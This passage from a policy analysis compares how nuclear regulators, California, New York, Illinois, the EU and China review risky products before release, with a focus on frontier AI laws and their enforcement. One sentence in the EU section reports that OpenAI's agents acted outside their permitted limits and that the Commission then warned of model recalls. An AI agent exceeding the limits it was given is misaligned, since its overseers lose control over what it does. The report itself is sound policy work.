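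President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It told the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an existing reactor may continue to operate. A cap limits the hourly fees that the NRC can collect from the applicant, so a slow review costs the agency money. A reactor is not approved automatically if the agency is late, but the research on FDA deadlines suggests that reviewers may still feel pressure to approve it.

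Trump's order also directs the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Under the 1987 ruling, those benefits cannot justify less than adequate protection, and an executive order cannot override the statute. But the NRC could loosen its requirements by revising its estimate of the danger from radiation. The order directs it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose does some harm, which the order calls scientifically unsound. If the NRC agreed, it could permit higher doses without citing cost as a reason.

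In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a third licensing route that Congress had requested in 2019. The older rules mainly suit large reactors cooled by ordinary water, but many new designs use other coolants. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the new route as optional and less prescriptive. Applicants can use risk analysis to justify different designs and ways of operating. Failure rates calculated for a new type of reactor may be as unreliable as those for the 787's batteries. However, rules written for water-cooled reactors may require equipment that a different design does not need and fail to cover hazards specific to it.

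An October 2026 rule lets companies reuse evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the military. Opponents feared that it would bypass independent civilian review and bring in weaker safety standards, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that applicants must meet all the usual requirements. Applicants must also identify differences in design, site and hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explains. Requiring this is a sensible safeguard against the mistake made with the 737 MAX. But the executive order tells the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments have already addressed, which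 would leave it less able to find their errors.

Under a rule published in November 2026, the NRC will also require most contested hearings to finish within 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on their complexity. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that earlier hearings often took years. Hearings will now start soon after the judges accept an objection, without waiting for the staff to finish its technical review, so opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. The NRC says that the licensing standards have not changed.

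Critics also doubt that the agency can remain independent of the White House. The executive order requires the NRC to revise its rules with the president's budget office and the cost-cutting team known as DOGE. When Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove any commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later he dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson. The administration argues for closer control on the grounds that the NRC had become so averse to small risks that it ignored the harms of other energy sources, such as air pollution.

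Faster reviews also depend on experienced staff, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the departures included "the very senior, most experienced folks". In July the agency proposed a further 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The remaining staff therefore have to rewrite the rules while reviewing new types of reactor to tighter deadlines. In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its outside safety committee, which could have caught some of their mistakes.

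## California and New York: bans on unreasonable risk and the disclosure laws that replaced them

Legislators in California and New York passed bans on releasing dangerous AI models and relied on developers to certify their own compliance, rather than licensing models as the NRC licenses reactors. California's governor vetoed the first ban in 2024. New York's governor signed the second in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. Both states now require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

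### How the standard in SB 1047 changed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The draft of 8 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as a biological weapons attack or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage.

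Developers cannot test a model before it exists, so the draft let them make the determination if the new model would be no more capable than an existing one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. They then had to certify their reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

The determination, the strictest test in the draft, only exempted a developer from the other duties. A developer that could not make the determination could still train and release the model, but had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk of disaster remained.

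Legislators loosened that test and then dropped it:

- Later in April, the California Legislature changed a verb in the bill, which now would "authorize" developers to make the determination instead of requiring them to.
- By 5 June, the California Legislature had renamed it a "limited duty exemption". A developer now needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, which the draft defined as less than full or practical certainty.
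- A committee of the California Assembly then proposed removing the exemption. In the final bill every covered model carried the same duties, and most of them required the developer to take reasonable care.

The April draft required developers to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, which a developer with inconclusive test results could not have done. Under the final bill, that developer could have met its duty of care by investigating sensibly and installing suitable safeguards. The commentator thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reassured readers that reasonable care was the ordinary common-law standard and that nobody would have to prove anything. That was largely true for developers, but it meant the state would have had to prove its case in court.

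### What the final bill would have required

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* in late August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. A state agency could change the compute figures from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar figures, apart from inflation adjustments.

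The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes committed by a model with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build the means to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure.
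2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards.
3. Within 30 days after release, a senior officer had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.
4. Every year, the developer had to reassess its precautions and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor to check its compliance.

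The attorney general would thus have received the signed statement when the model might already have been in public use for a month.

The ban forbade a developer to release a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same rule applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. Read literally, this was a duty of result, but a court would probably have looked at the developer's precautions to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill listed factors for judging reasonable care, including the quality of the safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols for similar models.

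Comparing a developer with its competitors gives a court concrete evidence. But the bill made every factor relevant and none conclusive, so industry custom alone would not have decided the outcome, just as it did not in the tugboat case.

Only the attorney general could sue under the ban. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would be $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one. If a developer skipped its tests but caused no harm or imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a court order but not this penalty.

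### The dispute over SB 1047 and the veto

Supporters of the bill, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted precautions in place before a disaster. According to a later California Assembly analysis, the reasoning was that if capabilities jump suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to mitigate. Supporters could also point out that the large developers had already promised to test for dangerous capabilities, so the bill would mainly hold them to that promise. Anthropic, after winning several amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

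OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. Others objected that the bill regulated a general technology when the danger lay in particular uses. IBM had made a similar argument in the Senate in 2023.

Many of the bill's opponents worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot control what others do with them. The final bill addressed part of this objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and anyone else who fine-tuned a copy heavily enough became responsible for it. The bill was less clear about lightly altered copies. The original developer was responsible for derivatives, but a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, and cheaper fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.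 Developers still had to consider such modifications when testing, but a court would have had to decide how far the ban applied to them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Stateline reports that he thought small models could be "equally or even more dangerous" and worried that the bill would curtail innovation. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first reason would justify a law covering more models, while the others would justify a lighter or narrower one.

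Newsom's objection about small models was partly right. The bill had a fixed floor of $100 million, so the state agency could not have extended it to a dangerous model that cost less to train. But the law he signed a year later also starts at 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. He apparently found the threshold more acceptable when it triggered lighter duties.

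### California's replacement, SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report stressed evidence and transparency. SB 53, also by Wiener, followed that approach. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose combined revenue with affiliated companies exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

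A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk,
- the precautions it takes when a model reaches them,
- how it reviews those precautions when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company,
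- its use of outside evaluators,
- its protection of unreleased model weights.

The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The report may appear on the day of release, so nobody outside the company has to read it before then. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which includes the use of some models that have not been released to the public.

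Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The California Assembly noted that late amendments had narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident to cover only those that cause harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, now counts only if it results in death or injury. Under SB 1047, a theft would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The authorities may therefore not hear about a theft until it is too late to prevent the harm.

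Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association objected even to this lighter law, telling Stateline that the bill would create an "overly prescriptive and burdensome framework".

### New York signs a ban and replaces it

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025, while SB 53 was still under debate. The bill was shorter than SB 1047 and left out the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duties before training. But it kept the ban: a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer also had to implement "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk before deployment.

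Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through crimes a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Harm inflicted by a human attacker counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions resemble those in an ordinary negligence case and made the ban much narrower than it first appears.

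However, the act did not define an unreasonable risk or list factors for judging one. Governor Kathy Hochul complained in her signing memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Courts apply equally vague standards in negligence cases, but usually after an accident, when what went wrong is known. A developer has to decide whether to release a model without that knowledge, and a wrong decision could have cost it $10 million, or $30 million for a repeated violation. The state removed the ban, though it could have kept it and let a regulator fill in the details, as the FDA does for drug trials.

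According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's law. Under the compromise, she signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and legislators promised a second bill to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

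The original act was to take effect 90 days after it became law. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives that date as 19 March, so New York formally had a ban on unreasonably risky deployment for eight days before the amendment moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

The amendment to the RAISE Act repeals the entire December article and replaces it with one that contains neither the ban nor the duty to install safeguards before deployment (New York State Senate, 2026). Many descriptions of the Act still rely on the December text, and some accounts of the amendment omit its most important effect, the end of the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, for example, lists a new revenue threshold, lower penalties and a later start, but doesn't mention this.

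| | SB 1047, vetoed | RAISE Act, December 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
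| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty, later violations | 30% of training compute cost | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

From January 2027, New York's rules on frameworks and transparency reports will largely copy California's. New York's wording is slightly stricter, because a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and demand further reports. California's law has no comparable regulator.

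New York still places one condition on deployment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This amounts to registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day in addition to its unpaid share.

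### Can a developer's own promise be a standard of diligence?

Both laws require a developer to comply with a framework that it wrote itself. If the developer promises in its framework not to release a model with a certain capability until particular safeguards work, releasing the model before then breaks the law. The promise is in effect a ban that the attorney general can enforce. A detailed promise can be easier to enforce than a standard like "unreasonable risk", because a court can compare what the developer did with what it said it would do.

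Developers, however, choose how much to promise. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while a second promises only to consider its test results carefully before release. Both then release models that provide such help. The first has broken the law, but the second has probably complied, as long as it considered the results and described them honestly. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less.

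A developer can also change its framework, but California and New York require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither statute explicitly requires the developer to publish the change before relying on it, so a company could apparently relax its framework, release a model and publish the justification afterwards. Neither law requires the justification to be a good one, though a weak one might embarrass the company.

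The ban on false statements comes closer to a duty of diligence. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception resembles the due diligence defence in the Securities Act. A company that called its model harmless without testing it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. But the rule, like that act, requires only honesty about the danger and does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

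The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, takes in $1 million in less than a day. If holding back a model would cost it a week of sales, the fine for one violation would be a poor deterrent, although bad publicity and lawsuits might strengthen the deterrent.

A self-written framework therefore requires only as much diligence as the developer chooses. Publication can still improve practice over time, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare frameworks, and a court hearing an ordinary negligence claim could treat the better ones as evidence of what a careful developer does. New York's law expressly preserves duties under other laws, but it does not let victims sue for breaches of the act itself.

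### Audits in Illinois and proposals for minimum standards

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies annual independent audits as the law's most significant addition to the California and New York model.

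The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from January 2028, to hire an auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor all unredacted materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

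Independent audits address part of the weakness that BarChris exposed, because an outsider must now examine the records behind the developer's claims. But the auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, not whether they were adequate, so a company with a vague framework could pass every year. Audits are also annual, so a developer may release several models before anyone examines how it decided to release them.

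Illinois's law gives the state less information than California's SB 1047 would have. The California bill would have let the attorney general read the full audit report on request, while the Illinois authorities receive a version from which the developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) puts Illinois's maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as New York's.

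California added two laws on outside checks in September 2026, SB 813 on independent verification and AB 1405 on AI auditors. Early drafts of SB 813 let the state designate private bodies to certify models whose developers volunteered, and gave those developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 originally required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Such schemes can make outside checks more trustworthy, but a register of auditors does not require developers to hire one. If a certificate protects its holder in court, a lax certifier could also leave victims without compensation.

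A New York bill introduced in May 2026 by Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, would deal more directly with weak frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. This would bring back the idea of unreasonable risk and answer Hochul's complaint, since a regulator would tell developers in advance what they had to do. The bill would still not require anyone to approve a model before release.

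Official evidence on how these laws work will arrive slowly. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of incidents. New York's office must do so starting in January 2028, and the Illinois agency must publish its first summary by January 2029. All three will combine the incidents and remove names, so readers may not learn which developer had a problem or whether it had followed its framework. Congress could also override the state laws before the summaries are published.

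## The European Union's duties before a model is placed on the market

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Unlike the laws of California and New York, it also lets a regulator order a model off the market. The Act has one set of rules for AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or face recognition, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. If a company builds a general-purpose model into hiring software, the first set applies to the software and the second to the model.

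### High-risk systems and conformity assessment

An AI system is high-risk if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes, or if it affects the safety of a product that already needs an outside check under other EU laws. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

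The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who performs the assessment. A notified body is an outside testing organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
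| Other listed purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever must assess the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Without these standards, a provider of a face recognition system must go to a notified body instead of assessing the system itself, because it has no detailed text to check its work against.

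*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties to the dates in the table because standards were not ready for the original deadline of August 2026. Systems on the market before the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives providers a reason to release systems before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

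A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider can avoid reassessment by describing the expected changes in its original documentation.

For most of the listed purposes, the Act lets providers certify their own systems. Where a notified body is compulsory, the provider needs that body's certificate before selling the system, and a failure to reply does not count as approval. This certificate is the closest thing to a licence in the Act, and the requirement does not apply to general-purpose models.

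### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The stricter rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. This is broader than the catastrophic risk that American bills cover.

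The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are words or parts of words. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, which addresses one of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

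A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should normally hear about a model well before release. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

Article 55 then imposes four duties:

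- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave),
- assess and mitigate systemic risks,
- track and report serious incidents,
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the duty to mitigate, which covers risks from both developing and releasing a model. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain, or expressly forbid releasing a model that exceeds a risk limit.

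These duties also apply when a developer builds its model into a system it sells. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that counts as placing the model on the market. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. However, the Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, so it is less certain whether the Act applies to a model that never leaves the company.

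### From risk assessment to a release decision

The detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may choose whether to sign it. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), turns the general duty to mitigate into a sequence of steps ending in a decision about the model:

1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks its model could pose, and describe scenarios in which each risk would lead to harm.
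2. **Analyse them.** The signatory tests the model, gathers outside evidence, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a verbal judgment.
3. **Set acceptance criteria.** For each of the four compulsory risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The signatory must explain why its criteria would keep the risk acceptable.
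4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The decision covers each risk and the overall risk. It must leave a safety margin for tests that understate the model's abilities, later improvements, and safeguards that may fail.
5. **Hold back or restrict the model if they are not.** The signatory must add safeguards, limit access or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. If the model is already on sale, it may have to withdraw it.
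6. **Report to the AI Office.** This is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The model report must justify the decision to proceed and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Suppose a developer sets three risk tiers for biological weapons. A model in the first tier offers no more help than a search engine, one in the second helps trained biologists, and one in the third could guide a novice. The developer considers the second tier acceptable with filters on dangerous questions, but not the third. In tests, its new model nearly reaches the third tier. Skilled users might get more out of the model than the testers did, so the developer should apply its safety margin and treat the model as third-tier. It would then have to strengthen the safeguards or keep the model off the market.

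The commitment, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to decide on this basis whether to continue developing or using a model, as well as whether to release it. California's SB 53 does not itself require a developer to stop when risks are unacceptable.

### Deadlines and exceptions

A signatory must have its safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It must also complete the full risk assessment before release. During development, it need only run lighter tests at stages it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

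The model report is due by the day of release. The company can submit it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report explaining the decision to proceed. A company can therefore release a model about three weeks before the AI Office sees the full evidence. Signatories generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, or sooner if something seriously weakens the justification.

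The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. CSIS lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to people, property or the environment. Under the Code, a theft of model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody has been hurt, whereas California's law covers such a theft only if it results in death or injury.

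Besides testing the model themselves, signatories must normally let independent evaluators test it. A company may skip the independent testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a separate section on similarly safe models in its sample framework for companies that want to follow the Code.

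The first exception saves companies from repeating expensive work on minor variants. But the developer makes the comparison and could miss a new danger, as happened with the 737 MAX under the process for changed aircraft designs. The second exception could become common if good evaluators are scarce, although a company that uses it must allow for the greater uncertainty in its risk assessment.

### What signing the Code changes

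Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, which the Commission has already accepted as adequate. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting a fine. But signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as the preamble to the Omnibus confirms, whereas meeting harmonised standards does. A signatory could therefore follow every step in the Code and still be found to have failed to mitigate a serious risk.

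A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55. It must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code and explain any gaps, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

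*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Meta must still comply with the Act, but without the code, it and the Commission have no agreed method for deciding whether one of its models is safe enough.

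### The Commission's powers and their first use

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that enforcement started a year later, to give companies time to work with the AI Office. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents. It can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined. The Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may request a recall without such an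 evaluation if the recall is necessary and appropriate, though EU law also requires it to act proportionately.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office is responsible for enforcement on general-purpose models, and national authorities for most other AI systems. The maximum fine for breaching the model rules is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

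The Commission first used these powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

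In September, after OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, so that it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it. By early December, it had apparently neither fined a developer under the new model rules nor restricted a model.

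### Is this a deployment ban without a licence?

The Act does not require a licence to release a model, but a developer that releases one with unacceptable risks may face a fine and a recall. For companies that signed the Code, this is roughly a ban on deploying such models. They have promised to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and breaking that promise would be strong evidence that they had failed to mitigate the risks. For other companies, the ban is only implied by the duty to mitigate, and the Commission would have to argue that this duty sometimes requires withholding a model altogether.

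In either case, the developer decides first. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and its exemption for research and testing could give a developer grounds to contest an early one. Developers therefore certify their own models, which the Commission can later recall, whereas the FDA or the NRC must approve a product before it is used.

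It is unclear how quickly the Commission could reverse a developer's decision. The Commission must consult a board of national representatives before evaluating a model. Developers also have procedural rights that, according to a recital on Springlex, come from the EU's general rules on market surveillance. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue first, and the Commission can close a case by making the developer's promises binding. It has no deadline for reaching a decision. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend it.

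An urgent restriction might take days, but a disputed evaluation could take months, and the model would normally stay on sale in the meantime. A recall also would not remove weights that users had already downloaded.

The Act contains a more explicit ban elsewhere. Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has prohibited placing on the market an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if it lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban also covers systems designed for this purpose. Under the Omnibus's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This comes close to a general rule against release without due diligence, and it requires no licence. A similar rule on catastrophic risk would be much harder to apply,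 because testers can check for this harm by prompting a system for a prohibited image and seeing whether it produces one.

### The criticism that developers set their own criteria

Under the Code, the company that wants to sell a model also decides how much risk is acceptable. It could set its risk tiers so that its next model falls just below the unacceptable tier. CSIS reports that during the drafting, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry replied that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond what the Act requires. The final compromise requires outside evaluators to test the model, with the exceptions described above, but they do not choose the criteria.

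The main reply to this criticism is that nobody yet knows enough to write good thresholds into law. Fixed limits could quickly become outdated, and they would be only as good as the tests behind them. The Code instead limits the developer's choice of criteria, which must be measurable and include a safety margin. Methods must usually match at least the state of the art. A developer must also defend its criteria to the AI Office, which receives the model report without the cuts companies can make to the public version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide.

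That reply depends on whether the AI Office can find the weak points in a justification and is willing to act on them. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

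Political pressure may matter as much as staffing. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Researchers and civil-society groups still urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If the AI Office never rejects a developer's criteria, companies will have little reason to make them strict.

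## China's security assessment and registration before public release

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must test it against official criteria and obtain a filing number from the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This is officially a filing, not a licence, but in practice it works much like approval regulation. In the European Union, by contrast, a developer decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to release.

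### Which services need a filing number

China's main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that other companies build into their own software. Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

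The Measures do not define that phrase. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* suggests that regulators may apply it to services where people express opinions or join in activities, such as forums and blogs. The scope seems much wider in practice. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies on a commercial app publisher's website, lists translation tools and coding assistants among the products that may need to file.

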